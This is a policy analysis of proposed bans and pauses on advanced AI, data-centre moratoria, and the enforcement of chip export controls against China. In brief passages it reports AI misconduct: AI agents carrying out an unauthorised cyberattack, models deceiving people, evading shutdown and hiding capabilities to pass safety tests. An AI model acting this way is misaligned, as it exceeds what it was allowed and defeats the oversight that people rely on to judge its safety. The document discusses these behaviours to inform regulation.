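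State and local officials also have the powers they need to restrict data centres. Cities control zoning, and states issue permits and regulate electricity, so a governor can halt construction in a day without Congress. A megawatt limit is easy to write and check, whereas a ban on superintelligence depends on a contested definition. Voters can also punish officials who ignore them. In Piqua, they approved a ban and removed three city commissioners who had backed a Meta data centre, including the mayor.

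Rejecting a data centre also requires less sacrifice than limiting AI models nationally. A town that rejects one may lose jobs and tax revenue, but its residents can still use AI services that run elsewhere. A national limit could deny them access to better products. Its opponents would also say that it helps China, whereas a single town's zoning decision has little effect on competition with China.

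These victories are therefore weak evidence that voters would support restrictions on models. Angela Huffman, who helped to organise opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she does not oppose AI in general. The measures also did not reduce demand for computing, and the National Law Review's article suggests that owners of existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents. But Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned growth in US data-centre capacity, as Hashim reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Communities worried about water and noise could slow AI development more than any bill meant to do so, unless developers build elsewhere.

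### Opposition from Washington and the industry

President Trump has resisted calls for federal limits on AI and praised data centres as "money machines". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. The accord has no legal force, but opponents of legislation can cite it as an alternative.

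His administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republican lawmakers tried again to preempt state laws in November, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.

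The threat of litigation may discourage a state from keeping an AI law, even though an executive order can't repeal it. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set safety duties for developers of the largest models. As introduced in July, it would also stop states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Technology companies argue that they need one standard for all 50 states, and the cost of following many different rules probably falls hardest on small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to a three-year override because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith,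 *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The bill's override would apply to duties on AI developers, so it would probably not affect data-centre moratoria.

Industry money has funded two opposing political networks, neither of which has a ban as its stated aim. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million in the midterms to promote light regulation. Public First, funded by Amodei and other supporters of AI safety, spent more than $63 million to promote stricter rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

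Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17, but the comparison is misleading because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary where Public First spent $15 million supporting him. It then spent more than $4.1 million on a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points, and lost. Both results make it hard to argue that money decides these contests.

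Opponents of a pause also argue that China would continue while the United States stopped. Amodei wants any slowdown to be limited for this reason. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union. Rivalry with China does help supporters of limits on chip sales to the country. The House leaders of both parties support adding such limits to the annual defence bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

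### The midterms and the Congress of January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. AI mattered in some places but was not the main reason they won. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa used voters' unease about data centres in her campaign against Abbott in Texas. She won, even though Abbott had paused new data centre connections.

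The clearest change is that Democrats will control the agenda, since they will chair the committees, issue subpoenas and decide which bills reach a vote. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is already rewriting it to let states keep stronger laws, and may proceed without her Republican partner. New members include Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, and William Lawrence of Michigan, who campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause on AI development.

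Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat voted in favour. The morning after the election, Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a law within months requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, and that Trump might sign it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) is more cautious, because divided government makes the scope and timing of legislation uncertain.

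Congress looks more likely to act on electricity costs. On 9 November, the Senate, still under Republican control, voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect customers from costs caused by data centres. Sanders and Casar, by contrast, will have to reintroduce their bill because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins. Even with larger Democratic majorities, a permanent ban on superintelligence has little chance of surviving a veto.

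The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could therefore create the power to halt AI development temporarily without voting for a ban, though a future administration would have to be willing to use it.

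## What the proposed bans forbid

The bills that would halt advanced AI differ in what they restrict. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act applies to models, while an earlier bill from Sanders, S. 4214, applies to data centers. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, would let companies train large models but forbid them to release one without submitting to government testing. Who could escape each law, and how easily, depends a good deal on what it restricts.

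### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced this bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, almost three weeks after announcing it, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Besides the ban and the moratorium, the bill contains a licensing system that would apply once the moratorium ended.

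The sponsors worded their definition of superintelligence in three different ways in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gave the first on 3 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gave another the same day, and a release of 23 September, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, gave the third. Under each version, a system counts as superintelligence if it meets either the test of comparison with humans or the test of danger.

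| Sponsors' document | Comparison with humans | Test of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Could overthrow human governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
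| Press release, 23 September | Exceeds human performance across "most domains" | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" narrows the ban. A system that matched people at most intellectual work without exceeding them would meet the summary's definition but not the later one. Replacing "a broad range" with "most" narrows the ban again. Frontier models already match people at a fair range of tasks, including much programming and translation, so a prosecutor could have argued that the summary's definition covered products already on sale. That argument is harder to make about "most domains". The bill follows the later wording, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

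Even the narrower definition is hard to apply. There is no agreed list of cognitive domains, so whether a system exceeds humans in most of them depends on how one divides them up. The summary and both releases also leave open whether "human" means a typical adult or a leading expert. A system could outperform the typical adult in most domains for years before it outperformed the experts. The test of danger is also hard to apply, because nobody can safely run an experiment to find out whether a system could overthrow a government, and regulators would have to infer it from smaller tests.

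The bill partly deals with this by also restricting systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, also lists shutdown evasion, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. Testers can look for most of these traits in a model well short of superintelligence.

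But some existing models probably have a few of the precursor traits. Language models can deceive people, and OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in July. If the bill bans every system with any one of these traits, as Roll Call and HK01 suggest, it could outlaw current products. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. According to the sponsors' summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence, so a company might be able to fix a model with a precursor trait and keep it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

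### The pause and what follows it

The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would cover AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Because the threshold is based on compute, developers would know beforehand whether the pause applied to them. The EU imposes extra duties at the same threshold but doesn't require developers to stop.

According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy an unreleased one. Models already on the market could apparently stay there. A strict ban on modification would prevent a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw, unless the bill makes an exception for safety work.

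The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend heavily on the president, who would appoint the department's secretary. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or could fill them quickly to end it sooner and choose a secretary who would write permissive rules. Few agencies have every post filled, so a court might have to decide what "fully staffed" means.

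The secretary would adjust the compute threshold every year. Until there was a secretary, only another act of Congress could lower it, and better methods might meanwhile allow developers to build stronger models with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

Once the pause ended, developers and sellers of advanced AI could operate only if the department had granted them a charter. Roll Call reports that a developer would have to hand in its plan before starting work and obtain final approval before releasing the system to the public. This is a licensing system, and the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard.

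### Who could go to prison

The proposed ban on superintelligence would cover more than building it. Tom's Guide lists acquiring and distributing such systems among the forbidden acts, and HK01 adds owning and funding them, so an investor or a website that hosts models could break the law without training anything. It is less clear whether the government could build a superintelligence, because "no person or entity" might not cover a military project.

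Company decision-makers, and individuals who don't work for a company, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Employees who aren't decision-makers could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They would also punish attempts to circumvent the law.

The sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and assets associated with a violation. These penalties would frighten an American company, but the United States can't dissolve a company incorporated elsewhere, though it could seize that company's American assets and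 shut it out of the American market.

In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it. Prosecutors could prove this fairly easily against executives who trained a 10²⁶ model during the pause, but it would be much harder if a model unexpectedly exceeded humans in most domains, since the executives could argue that nobody had foreseen it. The rule might even discourage a company from testing its models early, because the results would be evidence of what its executives knew. Requiring every developer to submit a plan would reduce this problem, at least among developers who submit honest ones.

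### What happens outside the United States

The bill would make it American policy to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence by seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements.

A policy goal leaves the administration a lot of freedom. A president could use it to justify strict controls on chips, or satisfy it with talks that achieved nothing. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

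The bill may also allow Americans to work on superintelligence abroad, because US courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. But if the bill's ban on funding covers money sent overseas, it would prohibit American investment in a foreign project even where American law could not regulate the project.

Under Alex Sobel's bill of 8 September, British courts would also struggle to recognise a superintelligence before anyone had built one. Britain has far less control than America over the supply of chips. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but if it applied only to activity in Britain, Google could still train models in American data centres.

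### The data centre moratorium

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. It would stop people from building or upgrading AI data centres, but would not forbid anyone to train a model.

The bill counts a facility as an AI data centre if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". A facility also counts, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment that AI chips typically need, either liquid cooling or a power supply of at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack (a cabinet of computers). A server with eight H100 chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so two in one rack would reach that threshold.

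An inspector can check power and cooling from building plans, before anyone switches on a chip. But power and cooling are weak evidence of what the chips will do. A big liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting could count as an AI data centre even if it never ran an AI model.

The power test also exempts facilities that could complete a training run that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 20-megawatt site could run about 14,000 of them. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks.

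The "at scale" test is meant to cover such buildings and sets no minimum size. The bill doesn't define "at scale", so a court might apply it to a university's cluster or only to the largest commercial sites. The rule for counting separate buildings is also vague. Buildings under common ownership or operation count as one data centre if they stand on adjacent "or otherwise connected" sites, but it isn't clear whether a fibre-optic cable counts as a connection.

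Existing data centres could keep running, but their owners could not upgrade them. This probably rules out replacing old chips with better ones, although the bill does not define upgrading either. The bill would limit the growth of American computing power, but AI companies could keep developing models with the computing power they had on the day of enactment, which is enough for training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

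To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job displacement from AI, and share the industry's wealth with the public. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centres create union jobs and do not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. Affected communities would have to be able to reject new data centres. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium.

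No law can guarantee all of this, so under its own terms the moratorium might never end. But Congress could end it by voting to declare the conditions met or to repeal the act.

The Secretary of Energy would enforce the bill and could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines or prison terms. A court might order a builder to stop, but a company that expected a finished data centre to be worth more than its future permits might risk building anyway. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre's energy and water use, noise, wages and finances. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or the training runs they perform, so they would do little to reveal a dangerous project.

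### How the export clause tries to prevent displacement

A moratorium on building data centres in the United States would give American companies a strong reason to build them abroad. Section 4 of S. 4214 is designed to remove that option. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit the export of computing hardware for AI to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. The ban would cover hardware for AI data centres and for training or deploying models at scale outside them.

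The clause works by restricting the supply of chips. A data centre abroad is useless without chips, and American companies design most of the leading AI chips. To get them, a country that hoped to attract American developers would have to adopt safeguards much like those the developers wanted to avoid, so they would gain little by moving. The clause also responds to a condition recorded in the bill's findings. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said something similar about slowing down.

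The ban also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, including changes in who uses the hardware or what they use it for. Without these provisions, a buyer could lawfully import chips for an ordinary purpose and later resell them to an AI developer. The definition of hardware includes semiconductors and almost anything that contains them, but the ban depends on the intended use, so sales of ordinary laptops and phones could continue. A seller would have to find out how the buyer planned to use the hardware, which is difficult with a general-purpose product.

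The weakest part of the export ban is its standard for comparing foreign laws with American ones. The ban would take effect on enactment, before Congress had passed the laws that foreign laws must resemble, so Commerce officials would have to judge foreign laws against a list of aims that includes union jobs and shared wealth as well as safety. Even the EU does not require government approval before a company releases a general-purpose model, so a strict reading would cut off nearly every country, including allies. A lenient reading might accept any country with a decent safety law, and companies could then move there to escape the costlier labour and environmental conditions.

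A foreign country that adopted comparable safeguards could buy American chips and keep building data centres without a moratorium of its own, while construction in the United States stayed frozen until Congress passed American safeguards. The clause would then allow construction to move abroad, which it was meant to prevent, though the data centres built there would at least be subject to safeguards.

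The clause would not affect hardware that AI developers abroad already own and use. It covers goods but not services, so an American company could rent computing power from a foreign data centre that already had its chips. It would also have little effect on chips that foreign companies make without American technology. China is the main country trying to produce these.

### Bills and proposals that restrict less

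Some people who take superintelligence seriously want a milder law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the problem but did not endorse their ban. He told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is milder in this sense. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to an unofficial summary by Congress Docket. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. A year of fines at that rate, about $365 million, is in the same range as the cost of building a leading model, so a rich company might decide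 to pay unless the government set the fine far higher.

Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would test for loss of control and other dangers, and would have 360 days to recommend a lasting system of federal oversight, which could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill defines superintelligence only so that the department can assess how likely it is and how dangerous it would be.

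The bill's definition of "deploy", in the text from the U.S. Senate, covers any release, sale or other access outside the developer's custody, including an open-source release, so a company could not avoid the rule by giving its model away. The bill is less clear about a company's own use of a model, but a model that never leaves the company isn't deployed, even if the company's researchers use it every day to design the next one. The ban on deployment wouldn't stop this use, though the developer would still have to take part in testing.

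Anthropic put forward a draft in October that was narrower than the Sanders-Casar bill. On 30 November its chief executive, Amodei, proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. The fear is that each model will speed up work on the next until people can no longer check the results. Casar wants to prevent the same outcome, but his bill would halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans" rather than delay it.

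The slowdown from a wait would depend on how often new models appear. If a company finished one every six months, the rule would keep each new model out of AI research for between a third and a half of that time. The company could use the previous model in the meantime, so development would slow by less than that. Inspectors would also struggle to recognise a violation, because a company's programmers use AI for many kinds of work, and code that a model writes for an ordinary product may later help to train the next model.

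As another alternative to a general halt, the FRONTIER Act would let an official suspend work on a frontier model. The official could respond to a particular danger without relying on a fixed threshold, but only after someone had noticed the danger and persuaded the official to act.

### Capability, compute or megawatts

Capability is the most accurate trigger because it is what people fear. A law based on it would exempt a huge but harmless model and cover a small but dangerous one. But regulators can test a system only once it exists, and by then its developer has built what the law was meant to prevent. Test results may also be wrong. The definition of "scheming behavior" in S. 2938 includes hiding capabilities from humans, and a model that did this could pass a test it should fail.

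A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, since it has to decide how many chips to use and for how long. A regulator who knows the plan can stop the run before it produces anything. But any fixed limit becomes steadily weaker as AI methods improve. Legislators also disagree about where to set the limit: the Sanders-Casar bill would stop a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, while S. 2938 would not restrict it.

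Power capacity is the easiest of the three to verify but the poorest guide to danger. A site that serves millions of chatbot users may draw as much power as one that trains a frontier model, and an operator can switch a finished building from one task to the other. A limit on power capacity makes most sense as a way to slow the whole industry or to help inspectors decide where to look.

The triggers can make up for each other's weaknesses, and the Sanders-Casar bill uses two of them. Its compute limit could restrain developers while regulators worked out how to test for dangerous capabilities. Its ban on superintelligence and precursor traits would then apply even to models trained below the limit. Using both triggers seems better than relying on either alone, provided the new department can devise tests that work.

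| Text | What triggers it | What it would forbid | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Capability for the ban, 10²⁵ operations for the pause | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced development until a regulator is ready | Disputed definition; strong models trained below 10²⁵; foreign developers, unless diplomacy or export controls stop them |
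| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | AI use "at scale", or more than 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | Building or upgrading AI data centres, and exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws | Training in existing data centres; rented computing abroad; no fines or prison terms |
| Sobel's UK bill | Capability | Superintelligence | Training in other countries |
| S. 2938 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Deployment without taking part in federal testing | A company's internal use of its models; training at or below 10²⁶; expiry after seven years |
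| Amodei's proposal | Use of a new model in AI research | Using the model to build its successor for 60 to 90 days | Violations hard to see from outside; use of older models; no limit after the wait |

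## Countries that refuse or cheat

A country can escape an international ban on advanced AI by refusing to join, or by joining and then cheating. A country that refuses breaks no promise, so it can openly build data centres, recruit researchers and connect its sites to the ordinary grid. Its main difficulty is getting chips, because the countries that control the chip industry may refuse to sell to it. A country that joins and then runs a secret programme may still be able to buy chips, but it has to keep some of them out of the official count and hide the electricity they use and the people who work with them.

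Neither a country that refuses nor one that cheats needs much hardware, money or power by a government's standards. By the figures used earlier, 30,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. They would cost a little under $1 billion at 2025 prices and draw roughly 42 megawatts. The same chips would reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, in about a day.

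A country that honors the agreement could also appear to be cheating. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no trace in financial or supply-chain records. A government could not give an accurate count of its country's chips if many were traded on the black market.

No country has signed a ban yet, so the best current test of enforcement across borders is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Like a country that refuses to join a ban, China never agreed to the controls, and selling the restricted chips is not a crime there. American officials therefore have to stop the trade without China's help.

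The controls are an imperfect test because they are meant to preserve an American lead, which can survive some leakage. A ban on dangerous training has the harder task of keeping the absolute number of uncontrolled chips low. But the US government has changed its rules so often that the results probably understate what a steady policy could achieve.

### What American companies may sell to China

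The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20 too, but the government relented three months later.

In January 2026 BIS loosened the rules for a much stronger chip, Nvidia's H200. Officials had presumed they would refuse a licence for it, but under a rule in the Federal Register (2026) they now consider each application for the H200 and its equivalents on its merits. The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay American orders, and it can ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips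 remotely. The change does not apply to the more powerful Blackwell chips.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested by Chinese buyers, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Just over 30% of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, Lau and colleagues report. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a Commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China.

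### Smuggling through third countries

In 2023, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China if they tried (CNAS 2023). They thought the number should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds, well below what a single AI laboratory needs.

Smuggling probably exceeded even the forecast. By June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote for the think tank, had concluded that it was significantly undermining the controls. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that this was predictable because American chips perform better than those Chinese companies can buy legally, are available in larger numbers, and have more mature software. China also has a long history of smuggling American technology, and the smugglers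 have rarely faced penalties.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate: smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The table gives the median estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. The middle row is from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

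| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Zakaria | Taken from Grunewald and Fist | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, discounted allegations that may be false, and scaled up the rest to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's black market by the amount each seemed to sell and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which gave 700,000.

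The two results are close, but both rest on guesses. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. The agreement between the three estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch AI borrowed their assumptions about dealers.

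Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegedly diverted chips, and no court has decided either case.

The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which prosecutors say sent most of it on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China.

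Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Proven cases are far smaller. In one that ended in a plea deal, chips equivalent to 1,776 H100s reached China. In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly moving chips through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

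Epoch AI's lowest figure, 290,000 H100s, is still alarming for anyone designing a ban, because that many chips in a single cluster could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 100 days. But the chips aren't in a single cluster, and the national total greatly overstates what any one developer holds. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

American enforcement has been slow. Officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but BIS waited until 23 November 2026 to put it on the Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling it controlled technology without a licence. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, questioned whether the listing covered foreign-made goods that contain American technology, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS replied that it is now illegal to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed, wherever the chip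 was made.

The controls have at least made chips more expensive. Epoch AI says smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A start-up might respond to that markup by training a smaller model, but it would hardly stop a government that thought advanced AI would decide a war.

In six months, BIS approved the export of 879,000 chips to China, more than the median estimate for all the chips smuggled there in the previous two years. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so if the approved chips had been delivered, they would have added more to China's computing power than smuggling did in those two years.

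### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip can rent one in another country and use it over the internet. This was arguably legal until November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that the 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China but didn't specify whether renting counted. BIS had also advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer.

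Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of American AI chips. Megaspeed alone bought Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. These figures suggest a large rental business but don't measure how much of the capacity went to Chinese customers. The scale of renting is therefore less certain than that of smuggling, and Epoch AI leaves renting out of its estimate.

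Under a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if a data centre won't say who its customers are, the law presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

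"Significant" means more than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Running together, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶, so the limit would keep Chinese companies from renting enough chips at one site for a frontier training run. That limit would be too high for a ban as strict as Scher and colleagues', since 750 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in under six weeks.

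The rule may not survive in court. BIS maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, though many of the data centre operators that did so probably thought it was legal. BIS itself had earlier supported a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate the practice, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

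If governments did agree on a ban, renting chips abroad would probably be the easiest of these channels to close, because the host country's government can order the data centre's operator to cut off a customer. Smuggled chips are out of reach once they arrive. Cutting off rented chips still requires the host government to cooperate. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The United States has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions.

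### Chips made in China

China's long-term answer is to make its own chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for the H20 was about 1.8 million a year. Both figures seem to date from 2025, so Huawei may make more now.

Comparing the number of chips also exaggerates the shortfall. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's raw computing power, so 1.8 million of them would equal roughly 270,000 H100s. Still, Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally obtained the equivalent of at least a million H100s, at home and abroad, by the end of 2025, which is much more than one company's output of 200,000 chips a year.

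Equipment is the main constraint on Chinese chipmakers. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China can't buy. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet machines, which are slower and more wasteful at the finest scales. American lawmakers say that Chinese companies have bought such tools for older factories and later moved them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

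Critics argue that the controls speed up this effort. A Chinese developer that can't rely on American chips has to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei revenue, experience and programmers who write software for its products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who would profit from access to the Chinese market, has long argued that American companies need to compete there.

China's behaviour gives the critics some support. When Washington lifted its export restrictions on the H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. Its leaders were apparently willing to accept fewer chips in the short term for more independence later. The tiny deliveries of H200s are consistent with this, although the American conditions on each sale may also explain them.

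The black market is evidence on the other side. Chinese buyers pay up to twice the normal price for smuggled Nvidia chips, which they would not do if Huawei could meet their needs. The Action Fund says that China depends on the West for over 90% of its AI computing power, and that the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has called chip controls the biggest barrier to progress. China also wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. Its 2015 plan, "Made in China 2025", set targets for domestic production.

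Both sides may be right, because controls make Chinese companies more eager to replace American chips but less able to do so. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the controls cover. Selling finished chips to China reduces demand for Huawei's, so restricting those sales could help Huawei. Selling manufacturing equipment helps Chinese factories directly, so the critics' argument is much weaker for controls on equipment.

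How much the objection matters for a ban depends on how long the ban has to last. If controls bring forward Chinese self-sufficiency from, say, 2036 to 2033, a three-year pause starting now would be almost unaffected. Scher and colleagues expect their restrictions might last for decades, which would give a determined holdout time to build its own industry whether or not the controls had sped it up.

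### Copying American models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and uses its answers as training examples. The new model can acquire many of the stronger model's skills for much less than they originally cost to develop, but its developer still needs training chips and a reasonably good model to start from.

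Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to "crack down on distillation" and tighten controls on chips, according to The National. The accusation may be true, though Anthropic would benefit commercially if rivals couldn't copy its products.

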